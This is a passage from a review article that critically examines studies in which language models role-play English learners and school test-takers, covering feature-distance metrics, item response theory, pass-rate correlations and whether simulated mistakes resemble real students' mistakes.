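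The published figures probably come from some other calculation. A difference in mutual information is negative whenever the L1 affects the model's English more than it affects the learners', yet none of the 560 figures for the seven L1s is negative. Taking absolute values could explain this, but each figure is also for a single L1. If *X* is the speaker's L1, it is the same for everyone in that group and so gives no information about their English. *X* would have to vary from one Japanese speaker to the next, and the researchers describe no such measurement. The figures can't all be JSD either, since some are above 2 and JSD never exceeds 1 bit.

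Neither version of the paper explains how to calculate the distances from the counts. The readme for the project's code, *Prior Knowledge Matters*, refers readers to notebooks for the "distribution calculation" and gives no formula. Gao and colleagues do graph how many instances of a feature the dialogues contain, with separate curves for human and generated speech. The distances most likely measure the gap between these curves. A lower distance is supposed to mean a closer match, but it would be unwise to infer more from the scale, for example that 0.2 is twice as far as 0.1.

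### What the L1 prompt changed

Eight features and seven L1s give 56 comparisons for each model. The L1 prompt brought GPT-4o closer to the human data in 45 of them and moved it further away in 11. Seven of the 11 are for quantifiers and numerals, one for each L1. The other four are spread over Cantonese, Thai and Urdu. The table shows these three L1s and Japanese, and each cell gives GPT-4o's distance from the human data without the L1 prompt and then with it.

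| Feature | Japanese | Cantonese | Thai | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 0.037 → 0.010 | 0.231 → 0.086 | 0.038 → 0.096 | 0.102 → 0.041 |
| Tense agreement | 0.305 → 0.031 | 0.034 → 0.021 | 0.257 → 0.072 | 0.078 → 0.133 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.685 → 0.160 | 0.326 → 0.045 | 0.589 → 0.311 | 0.291 → 0.057 |
| Modal verbs | 0.321 → 0.073 | 0.158 → 0.313 | 0.127 → 0.064 | 0.117 → 0.091 |
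| Quantifiers and numerals | 0.090 → 0.104 | 0.136 → 0.367 | 0.024 → 0.182 | 0.052 → 0.251 |
| Noun–verb collocations | 0.185 → 0.014 | 0.001 → 0.073 | 0.142 → 0.050 | 0.035 → 0.010 |
| Reference words | 0.695 → 0.183 | 0.449 → 0.138 | 0.625 → 0.504 | 0.529 → 0.205 |
| Speech acts | 1.894 → 1.154 | 0.817 → 0.373 | 1.099 → 0.561 | 0.822 → 0.311 |

Some of these changes are too small to trust. Gao and colleagues report no margins of error, but they print the distances for quantifiers twice, and for three of the models the two sets differ by up to 0.03. If GPT-4o's figures are equally uncertain, eight of its 56 changes could be noise, including the one for Japanese quantifiers. That leaves 38 clear improvements and 10 clear failures, so the general pattern still holds.

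The result for quantifiers is harder to explain. The baseline dialogues were closer to the learners, so something about playing a learner must have moved GPT-4o away from them. The researchers suggest that models tend to produce concise, conversational English, in which people often say "We bought apples" instead of "We bought some apples", but the baseline dialogues are conversational English too.

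The finding may also be unstable. *Prior Knowledge Matters* contains a table, apparently from an earlier version of the study, with the opposite result, in which the L1 prompt improved quantifiers for all seven L1s. For Thai, the distance fell from 9.227 to 0.049, whereas in the published table it rises from 0.024 to 0.182. This table also has 51 improvements out of 56 and much smaller distances for speech acts than the published one. It does not name the model, and the readme does not explain whether the dialogues, labels or calculation changed.

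The other four models also did better with the L1 prompt than without it, but by very different margins. This table shows in how many comparisons the prompt brought each model closer to the human data:

| Model | All features (of 56) | Subject–verb agreement (of 7) | Reference words (of 7) | Quantifiers (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
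| Llama 3 70B | 34 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A prompt with no effect would give about 28 of 56 by chance, so the evidence for the smallest model is very weak. Gao and colleagues rank Llama 3 8B last and conclude that size matters, but they rank the models by how much the prompt helped, which depends on how far the baseline was from the learners. For example, Llama 3 70B's ordinary English was already within 0.05 of the learners on reference words for every L1, so the prompt could hardly improve the match, and it made the match worse each time.

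The ranking changes when the models are compared by their final distance from the learners. With the L1 prompt, Llama 3 8B was closer to them than GPT-4o was in 31 of the 56 comparisons, including six of the eight for Japanese. For Japanese reference words, Llama's distance was 0.009 and GPT-4o's was 0.183. Either a small model can match learners' usage about as well as a much larger one, or the distance depends heavily on something other than the quality of the imitation.

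### Different conversations, different counts

The L1 prompt reduced the speech-act distance for every model and every L1, 35 cases in all. For GPT-4o, it was still the largest of the eight distances for each L1, at 1.241 for Korean and 1.154 for Japanese.

The figures for Llama 3 8B include an extra row for English, which presumably compares generated native English with the native speakers in ICNALE, with no learner role-play. For seven of the features, the distance in this row is between 0.008 and 0.134. For speech acts it is 0.823, about the same as the 0.766 for simulated Japanese learners. Much of the gap in speech acts therefore probably comes from the type of conversation and has little to do with learning English.

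The printed samples support this. In the ICNALE transcript, a student estimates their own score out of 100, discusses how to get over nerves, and explains why they preferred the role play to telling a story from pictures. The student mostly answers questions. The simulated learners plan a trip to Kyoto, look for detergent in a shop and arrange to study with a friend, so they also ask for help and make suggestions. The models were supposed to follow interview templates based on ICNALE, but these scenes are not much like interviews.

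The generated and human dialogues also differ in length. Gao and colleagues asked for conversations of 20 turns. The generated dialogues average about 517 tokens and the human ones about 376, although the larger figure may include the interviewer's lines. Almost every utterance is a speech act of some kind, so longer conversations tend to contain more speech acts. The graphs show plain counts, and the researchers do not mention adjusting them for length. Without that adjustment, a longer conversation would have higher counts for almost every feature, however well the model played its part. A weak model might also come close to the human counts if its conversations happen to be the right length.

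### Japanese learners or learners in general

Gao and colleagues conclude that models can reproduce patterns that depend on the L1. But they measured each simulated group's distance only from real speakers of the same L1, which does not test this directly. A small distance may reflect learner English in general. On tense agreement, for example, real learners of every L1 used fewer tense-marked expressions than native speakers, so a model could move closer to all seven groups just by using fewer of them.

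The researchers also read 30 generated dialogues per language and picked out examples that they linked to particular L1s. "Lahore University I study", from a simulated Urdu speaker, is convincing because Urdu puts the verb at the end. Other examples are less convincing. The researchers cite "Yes, a lot of plant. Many flower, very beautiful" as a case of Thai speakers leaving out markers of politeness, but its most obvious feature is the missing plural -s, which simulated speakers of Mandarin, Korean, Urdu and Cantonese also drop in the printed samples ("some part", "three year", "too many brand"). They also cite DeepSeek-V3's "We make some food" as part of an example of leaving out quantifiers, although "some" is a quantifier.

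In the one real transcript, the student restarts phrases ("a new - a new thing"), repeats "I think" and builds long, mostly grammatical sentences with "because". The student makes scattered mistakes, such as "half an year". The simulated speakers instead talk in short phrases, with a pause or a dropped word in nearly every line. One transcript is weak evidence, and testing this impression would require counting errors.

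### How often the simulated learners make mistakes

Matta and colleagues did count errors, though only for Japanese speakers. They prompted three models to translate Japanese sentences into English the way a Japanese learner would. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 received a version of Gao and colleagues' L1 prompt, again for an intermediate to upper-intermediate speaker. The prompt included a short interview with Kenta, who says "I from Tokyo" and studies a "computer thing".

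The third model, llm-jp-3.1-instruct, is a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. It could not handle such a long prompt, so it received a simpler one in Japanese, with instructions to include the grammatical errors that Japanese speakers are likely to make. The prompt described seven types of error and gave an example of each, such as "Those car are expensive" and "Yesterday, I go to the store". The evaluation used the same seven types, which should have given this model an advantage.

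GPT-4o listed every instance of each of the seven features (all of Gao and colleagues' except speech acts) and labeled it correct or incorrect. The features' error rates overlap because GPT-4o could mark an instance of one feature incorrect for a different error in the same words. In "Yesterday she go home", for example, the verb could count as an error in both tense agreement and subject–verb agreement.

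To compare usage, the researchers converted the seven counts to shares of their total and computed JSD, which measures the mix of features, not how often they occur per 100 words. For errors, they computed both JSD and BCD, but only BCD reflects whether there are too many or too few errors.

Their main comparison was with Japanese students' essays in ICNALE, and they repeated it with the interviews. Lower values are closer:

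| Prompted model | Usage JSD: essays / interviews | Error-rate JSD: essays / interviews | Error-rate BCD: essays / interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-3.1-instruct (1.8B) | 0.0346 / 0.0179 | 0.0658 / 0.0743 | 0.8523 / 0.8973 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0028 / 0.0140 | 0.0374 / 0.0104 | 0.5295 / 0.3761 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0084 / 0.0104 | 0.0191 / 0.0186 | 0.1925 / 0.1123 |

When the models' output was compared with the essays, GPT-4o had the best usage score of all six, including the trained models, but it made far too many errors. A study that measured only usage, as Gao and colleagues' did, would have ranked it first and missed the excess errors. The small model, by contrast, rarely made grammatical errors even though it was prompted to make them. Matta and colleagues suggest that this was because it was too small and had seen too few role-play prompts in training.

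The BCD values show how large these faults are. If a model's error rate is higher than the learners' for every feature, the sum of its rates is (1 + BCD)/(1 − BCD) times theirs. By this formula, GPT-4o's total is about 3.3 times that of the essays and 2.2 times that of the interviews. If a model's rate is lower for every feature, the ratio is (1 − BCD)/(1 + BCD), which puts the small model's total at about 8% of that of the essays and 5% of that of the interviews.

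Both models' ratios imply that the learners' own error rates were 1.47 times as high in the interviews as in the essays. Two such different models are unlikely to agree on this by accident, so the assumption behind the formula is probably sound. A ratio of 1.47 means that the essays and interviews are at least 0.19 apart in BCD (0.47/2.47). GPT-5.5's distance from the essays was also 0.19, so its error rates were at least as close to those in Japanese students' essays as the error rates in Japanese students' interviews were.

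This result is encouraging for GPT-5.5, but the standard is loose. Speaking in an interview is a different task from writing an essay, and two sets of essays would be more alike. Part of the gap between essays and interviews may also come from the labeling, since the researchers used different instructions for each.

GPT-5.5 was also more consistent than GPT-4o, ranking first or second among the six models on all three measures against both the essays and the interviews. GPT-4o's ranks for error-rate JSD and usage depended on the human sample. Its usage rank fell from first against the essays to fourth against the interviews.

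The main weakness of the comparison is that the models translated sentences while the students chose their own words. If the Japanese sentences required the same mix of modals, numerals and pronouns as the essays contained, any competent translation would score well on usage, so GPT-4o's 0.0028 may reflect the choice of sentences more than the quality of its role-play. The problem is less serious for error rates, which depend on how the model handles a feature when it occurs.

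Matta and colleagues did not have GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 translate the sentences normally, or as a learner with no stated L1, so their results do not show how much the notes about Japanese contributed. They also compared the prompted models only with Japanese learners. When they compared their own model, Dango, with speakers of other L1s, it was slightly closer to Korean speakers than to Japanese ones by error-rate JSD. GPT-5.5 might also be closer to Korean speakers, or equally close to all Asian learners.

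### Proficiency levels and newer models

All but one of the models were told to play an intermediate to upper-intermediate speaker, while the small Japanese model was told only that its English should be below native level. Neither study varied the level, so their results don't show whether a model told to write at A2 makes more mistakes than one told to write at B2, or whether those mistakes are typical of A2. ICNALE includes essays by real learners across this range, so a researcher could test both questions with existing data.

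The closest comparison is Do and colleagues' study of school pupils, although it used essay scores instead of CEFR levels. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated low-scoring pupils, it matched their rate of grammatical errors but made about 19 times as many capitalization errors. Asking a model for weak writing can evidently produce an exaggerated version of it. The comparison doesn't label the pupils' essays by L1, so it provides no evidence about L1 transfer.

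An example text might help a model more than a description of the learner would. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, a human text and had them write another in the same style. They varied the temperature at random. Some of the human texts were student essays, taken either from ELLIPSE, the corpus of English learners in American schools, or from Ivy Panda, a website that collects sample essays.

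They wanted to test programs that detect AI-written text, and many existing detectors did badly on the collection as a whole. However, an essay can escape detection without resembling learner writing, and the collection mixes learners with other writers.

Detectors can also rely on features that don't reliably distinguish AI writing from human writing. Thorat and Caines trained two kinds of classifier that performed about equally well on their own student essays. On essays from other sources, one wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human essays as AI-written, while the other could keep that rate to 0.66% and still catch 84% of the AI-written ones. Anyone who uses a classifier to compare simulated and real learners should therefore test it on a second corpus before trusting the result.

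GPT-5.5 is the newest prompted model in these comparisons, and it has been compared only with Japanese learners' English. The evidence for the other six L1s comes from models released in 2024 and covers how often features occur, not how often they are used incorrectly. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 gave different results, so findings for older models can't be assumed to apply to newer ones, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

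## Simulated test-takers, their scores and what they find difficult

Essays by real and simulated learners are hard to compare because the writers choose their own words and someone has to find the errors. Multiple-choice tests avoid both problems because everyone answers the same questions and the answers can be marked with a key. For some tests, the results of thousands of real students are also public. Test answers reveal less than essays, though, because they show whether a student can recognize the right option but not which words or constructions the student would have used.

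The pass rate of a question is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly. Researchers can check whether simulated students get as many questions right as real ones do, and whether the same questions have low pass rates in both groups. A simulator can do well on either check and badly on the other.

### Ability and difficulty

A pass rate depends on who took the test. A question that 90% of twelfth-graders get right might defeat most fourth-graders. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for analyzing tests, separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the students. Its simplest version is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives each student an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* on the same scale:

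*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *θ*))

A student whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit higher and 88% if two units higher. A program estimates the difficulties by finding the values that best explain the recorded answers. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so researchers have to fix the zero point, usually at the average student's ability.

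The model leaves out guessing and assumes that all questions separate strong students from weak ones equally well. In practice they don't, and *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a hard question may not distinguish between proficiency levels at all.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, used the one-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of each question, once from real students' answers and once from simulated students' answers. Psychometric alignment is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of difficulties. It is 1 if they rise together in a straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers tested the measure on two groups of 200 invented students answering 50 questions. The alignment was about 0.95, even when one group was much weaker than the other, but fell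 to 0.81 when ten of the questions had different difficulties for the two groups.

Because the measure ignores overall ability, a simulator can have perfect alignment and still score far too high. In this invented example, all the real students have ability 0 and all the simulated ones have ability 3:

| Difficulty of question | Real pass rate | Simulated pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 99% |
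| −1 | 73% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 27% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 91% |

The estimated difficulties differ only by a constant, so the alignment is 1. An examiner could use the simulation to rank the questions by difficulty, but would wrongly conclude that most students could answer the hardest one.

He-Yueya and colleagues demonstrated the opposite failure using 150 real students' answers to 50 mathematics questions. They shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every student kept the same score, so comparing only the score distributions would have shown a perfect match, but the correlation between the questions' difficulties before and after shuffling was only 0.07.

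They then had five models play individual students, using real details such as age, gender and eligibility for free school meals. The table gives the human-to-human baseline and the best alignment that role-play achieved:

| Learners | Human baseline | Best role-play result |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in England, mostly 11 or 12, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Children aged 16 to 30 months, English words | 0.97 | 0.61 |
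| English speakers learning Spanish on Duolingo | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The best results were about 60% of the baseline in all three cases. The baseline for Spanish is lower partly because the Duolingo learners got over 87% of their answers right, which leaves few mistakes for estimating difficulty.

### Simulated fifth-graders

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared scores as well as difficulties. They used a Norwegian reading test with 750 questions on 156 texts, which 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The questions were multiple-choice, true-or-false or lists of checkboxes, and each pupil answered about 30 of them. They divided the pupils into two halves, keeping classes together. One half was the target for the simulators, and the other supplied the human baseline.

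The prompt asked the model to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, aged 10 or 11, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". Each simulated pupil received the same questions as a real one. JSD here compares the distributions of pupils' scores, and the last column gives the correlation between real and simulated pass rates:

| Group | Average score | JSD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
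| Real pupils (target) | 0.687 | – | – |
| Real pupils (held-out half) | 0.661 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 | 0.246 |

Some of the JSD values exceed 0.693, the maximum in nats, so they must be in bits or be square roots.

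Random guessing has a lower JSD than any of the models, although its average score is slightly further from the pupils' average. JSD measures how much two distributions overlap, and luck spreads out the guessers' scores enough that some match those of weak readers. The models' scores cluster near 100%, where few children score.

Guessing also correlates better with the pupils' pass rates than the models do. A guesser will get half of the true-or-false questions right but will seldom tick exactly the right set of checkboxes, and the pupils also found the checkbox questions hardest. A correlation of about 0.4 is therefore possible on this test without reading the questions. The models' correlation is lower partly because they get almost everything right, so their pass rates vary little.

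The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because every simulated pupil had the same description, while the real pupils came from three grades and differed in ability. Even a perfect imitation of a typical fifth-grader would vary too little. But that doesn't explain an average of 0.974. The language of the prompt doesn't explain it either, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.963 instead of 0.966 when the prompt was entirely in Norwegian.

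Balog and Bakken's remedy was to restrict what the model could see. In their simulator, the model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers the questions from those facts alone. The number four comes from psychological research on working memory, which suggests that adults can hold about four items at once and ten-year-olds no more than that. In another version, the model sees the question before it reads and writes down at most two relevant facts. Each cell below gives the JSD and then the correlation:

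| Model | Ordinary role-play | Four facts | Two facts, question known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.679 / 0.241 | 0.093 / 0.301 | 0.475 / 0.455 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.713 / 0.290 | 0.086 / 0.304 | 0.470 / 0.454 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.732 / 0.255 | 0.188 / 0.224 | 0.618 / 0.397 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.773 / 0.246 | 0.120 / 0.236 | 0.668 / 0.285 |

Limiting the model to four facts corrected most of the error in the scores but barely improved the correlation. Choosing two facts for each question improved the correlation, but the scores remained much too high. Even the best correlation was only slightly above that of random guessing.

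A further check suggests that the improvement in JSD is easier to achieve than it looks, because random errors can correct most of the score distribution without containing any information about which questions are hard. The researchers randomly changed correct answers from the ordinary role-play to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. This lowered JSD to 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, almost as low as with four facts. Asking for 65–70% correct answers worked for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite but had little effect on Llama.

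Which facts the model kept also made little difference. The results were about as good when the program chose four at random from a list of twelve. Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting the amount of information makes the results more realistic, not that the model reads or remembers like a child. A child may get a question wrong by misunderstanding a sentence, but the restricted model often no longer has the sentence.

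### Naming a school grade

The Norwegian study tried one age group and one basic prompt. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested whether models could adjust to different grades. They used 249 mathematics and 240 reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a representative sample of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12.

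Eleven models first answered the questions normally and then as an average student in the grade. The shortest of the three role-play prompts only named the grade. Another also required reasoning and mistakes that suited that grade. The most detailed instructed the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer.

The researchers calculated each model's ability with the one-parameter model and converted it to a percentile among real students, so a perfect imitation of the average student would be at 50. These are some of the percentiles before and after the prompt named a grade:

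| Model | Mathematics, grade 4 | Mathematics, grade 8 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 65.1 → 58.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
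| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

With the same kind of instruction, o3-mini still scored among the best students, while Qwen2.5-7B dropped to among the worst. Across the eleven models, the average distance from the 50th percentile fell in every grade and subject, for example from 41.9 to 30.6 points in grade 4 reading. But no combination of model and prompt reliably matched the average student. LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, was no better at this than general models.

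Mistral-7B came closest overall, but its mathematics scores were already near the average without any role-play, so they probably reflect weakness in mathematics more than skill at imitation. Small differences between models are also unreliable, because with 61 to 106 questions per grade and subject, the percentile of a test-taker near the average has a standard error of roughly 8 to 11 points.

The *Education Week* article *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025) made the study widely known. The article reports that models without grade prompts scored 33 to 40 percentile points above the average student in reading, but those figures match the study's mathematics results.

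Role-played students can score too low on some tests and too high on others. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B play students taking several tests. On questions for Chinese third-graders, the real students averaged 0.83 and the simulated ones about 0.50. On the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the real average was 0.39 and the simulated one about 0.82. Within each test, almost all the simulated students had the same score. The researchers conclude that the model and the prompt determine how high the simulated students score, and that the real students' ability has little effect.

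### Which questions are hard

Another study of NAEP questions, *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), had much more encouraging results. It simulated classes of 300 students answering 631 mathematics questions. Each model played students at NAEP's four achievement levels rather than one average student, with 25% of the class below basic, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. Averaging three of Google's Gemma models gave the best results, with correlations between real and simulated pass rates of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

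These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the three models that had done best on the same questions. The average of all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74, which is still good.

This is consistent with the finding that no prompt produces an average student, because Srivatsa and colleagues measured how many questions a model got right, while Acquaye and colleagues measured whether simulated pass rates rose and fell with real ones. As in the invented example, a simulated class can score far too high and still correlate strongly with real students. Simulating four levels probably helped too, because a mix of weak and strong students produces intermediate pass rates, while a single near-perfect student gets nearly every question right.

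Small changes to the prompt affected the results. When Gemma-2-9B played a class of 50, giving the students varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72, while giving them all the same name had almost no effect. The researchers don't know why variety helps. The names might make the prompts more varied, or they might activate stereotypes about gender and ethnicity.

For second-language English, the best evidence comes from Cambridge reading questions at levels B1 to C2. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 504 of these questions to 18 models, along with NAEP questions on reading, history and economics. They asked for the correct answer, without role-play, and recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four options, on the theory that a model should give its answer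 a lower probability when a question is hard for people.

Large models put nearly all the probability on one option. Säuberli and colleagues therefore raised the temperature until the probabilities were as close as possible to the shares of people who chose each option. They used the same answers to set the temperature and to evaluate the models, which favors the models. Even so, the correlation between the probability of the correct answer and the human pass rate was only 0.32 to 0.56 on the B1 questions, the best set. On some history questions for fourth-graders it was negative, meaning that models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability where children did worse. The researchers advise against replacing people with models in this way when trying out a test.

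Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, did use proficiency prompts on Cambridge questions, but mainly to have models rate difficulty. They gave more than 20 models each question with its correct answer and asked for a rating, either with no role or from the point of view of a weak, average or strong student. Single roles had inconsistent effects, but averaging the ratings from all four versions raised the rank correlation with real difficulty from 0.36 to 0.52 for GPT-5, and from 0.30 to 0.36 for the average model. Neither this study nor Säuberli and colleagues' separated the human test-takers by L1, so they don't show whether a simulated Japanese speaker would find the same questions hard as a real Japanese speaker would.

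Results differ on whether a model can judge difficulty without simulating test-takers. When Acquaye and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of students would answer a NAEP question correctly, its estimates had a correlation of between 0.01 and 0.15 with actual difficulty. Li and colleagues obtained 0.55 from the same model on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Their prompt included the correct answer, and the SAT questions had only three difficulty labels (easy, medium and hard). Either might account for the difference, but neither team tried the other's prompt.

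*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes using many different models as test-takers instead of one model in many roles. He-Yueya and colleagues mixed ten models, but the mixture fell well short of human alignment in mathematics, probably in part because models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Säuberli and colleagues found that the models' results resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

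### Describing skills and past answers

A label such as "below basic" doesn't tell the model what the student can't do. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that listed five skills and described what the student could or couldn't do with each. These skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, were the ones needed for 15 fraction subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had solved. A student either has or lacks each skill, which makes 32 possible profiles.

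The prompt told the model to play an experienced mathematics teacher, rather than the student, and to predict the exact answers that a student with this profile would write.

The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the model predicted the answers of a typical student, with no profile. In another, it received profiles drawn at random. In the last, the profiles occurred in realistic proportions, which the researchers had estimated from the 536 real students. On their scale, the real students have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each cell gives the results for no profile, random profiles and realistic profiles, in that order:

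| Model | Average ability | Standard deviation | Rank correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 0.75 → −0.56 → 0.08 | 0.96 → 0.87 → 1.19 | 0.66 → 0.83 → 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (reasoning) | 1.35 → −0.48 → 0.16 | 0.22 → 0.91 → 1.16 | 0.24 → 0.86 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 1.40 → 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.56 → −0.91 → −0.82 | 0.23 → 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.74 → 0.73 |

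With realistic profiles, the two Gemini models came close to the real students in level, spread and difficulty at once, which hadn't happened with any of the role-play prompts. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the typical error in question difficulty (root-mean-square error) fell from 6.31 units to 0.90. Mistral Small is another example of a model that got the order of difficulty roughly right but the level wrong. With random profiles, its rank correlation was 0.74, but it made the questions look 2.8 units too hard on average.

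The realistic proportions came from the same students whose results the models had to match, so that condition shows the most that such information could help. Random profiles, which lacked this advantage, already produced most of the gain in rank correlation. With only 15 questions, however, a correlation of 0.86 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95. The problems have also been public for decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

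Variety improved less than one would expect from the averages. The 536 real students produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 5 without profiles, 133 with random profiles and 56 with realistic ones.

The results also depend heavily on the student profiles. If researchers write in the prompt that half the class can't borrow from a whole number, the problems that require borrowing will be hard for that class. The model still has to work out which problems those are and what would go wrong, but the researchers have already told it what students struggle with. Test designers often have a list of skills for a mathematics test, but a list for free writing in a second language would be much longer and harder to agree on.

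Jiang and colleagues instead gave the model each student's past results. Their system summarizes the student's earlier answers, infers what the student is likely to know about the current question and what mistake they might make, and predicts an answer consistent with those inferences. The simulated students averaged 0.828 on the Chinese test and 0.384 on the Brazilian one, almost the same as the real averages of 0.831 and 0.394. The rank correlation between real and simulated students' scores was about 0.7 on both tests.

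Predicting which questions each student would miss was much harder than matching the student's total score. On the Chinese test, the system was right 75% of the time about whether a student would answer a question correctly. Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 83% of the time, although it would have identified none of the students' mistakes. On the Brazilian test, the system was right 63% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting a wrong answer.

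Neither study isolates how much of the improvement comes from predicting a student instead of playing one. Zhou and colleagues used the teacher's point of view in all three conditions, so their gain came from the profiles. Jiang and colleagues gave a role-playing model the same description of the student that their own system received, and the role-playing model's scores stayed bunched together. But their system also had extra steps and constraints, which may matter more than the point of view.

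### Why the correlations differ

Correlations with real difficulty vary widely from study to study. These are the ranges across models, without averaging models together:

| Study | Questions | What the model was asked to do | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balog and Bakken | Norwegian reading | Play a typical fifth-grader | 0.24–0.33 |
| He-Yueya and colleagues | Mathematics, England | Play a student with given personal details | 0.20–0.58 |
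| Säuberli and colleagues | L2 English reading, B1 | Answer correctly | 0.32–0.56 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | US mathematics | Play students at four levels | 0.40–0.78 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fraction subtraction | Predict answers from random skill profiles | 0.49–0.76 |

The task explains part of the pattern, as the two studies with the highest correlations told the model explicitly that students differ in ability. The questions also affect the correlation, which tends to be higher when they range from very easy to very hard. If a model gets nearly every question right, its answers can't be used to tell easy questions from hard ones. Models averaged at least 0.956 on the Norwegian test, but several models used by Acquaye and colleagues got a quarter or more of the NAEP questions wrong even when trying to answer correctly.

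That may be why weaker models often make better simulated students. In Balog and Bakken's study, the most capable models were the furthest from real pupils in ordinary role-play, and Gemma simulated students on NAEP questions better than stronger models did. But Llama 3 8B and Gemma-3-27B were about equally good at answering the NAEP questions, and Llama's correlations were around 0.43 while Gemma's were at least 0.70. In He-Yueya and colleagues' study, the larger Llama model also simulated young children's vocabulary better than the smaller one did.

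With skill profiles, the advantage shifts to stronger models. Given random profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.86 when it reasoned before answering and 0.54 when it didn't. The smaller Qwen 3.5 27B produced simulated students who were too weak, reaching only about the average human level even when they had all five skills. A model needs to understand fractions well to work out how a student who lacks one skill will do on each problem.

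## Whether the simulated mistakes are the ones students make

Three pupils add 1/2 and 1/3 incorrectly. Ana converts the fractions correctly to 3/6 and 2/6, then miscounts and writes 4/6. This is a slip, and she will probably get the next question right. Ben adds the tops and the bottoms and writes 2/5. He has a misconception, a wrong rule that he will use again, so he should write 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5. Chloe writes 7/11, an arbitrary answer that nobody can explain.

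All three answers would be marked wrong on a test, so a simulated class could match a real one in its scores and in which questions it finds hard, even if its students make Chloe's mistake and the real students make Ben's. A teacher who practiced on the simulated class would never see the rule that real students need to unlearn.

A single wrong answer often doesn't show why a student made the mistake. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides 1.7 million answers by 5,000 school pupils to mathematics problems. One problem asks how many batches of spice mix a cook can make from 9 cups of chili powder, at 3/4 cup per batch. The answer is 12, but one pupil wrote 27. The pupil may have started to multiply 9 by 3/4 and stopped halfway, or may believe that only the top of a fraction matters. To judge whether simulated mistakes are realistic, researchers therefore need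 many answers, or a record of the work behind them.

### Logical errors in Java programs

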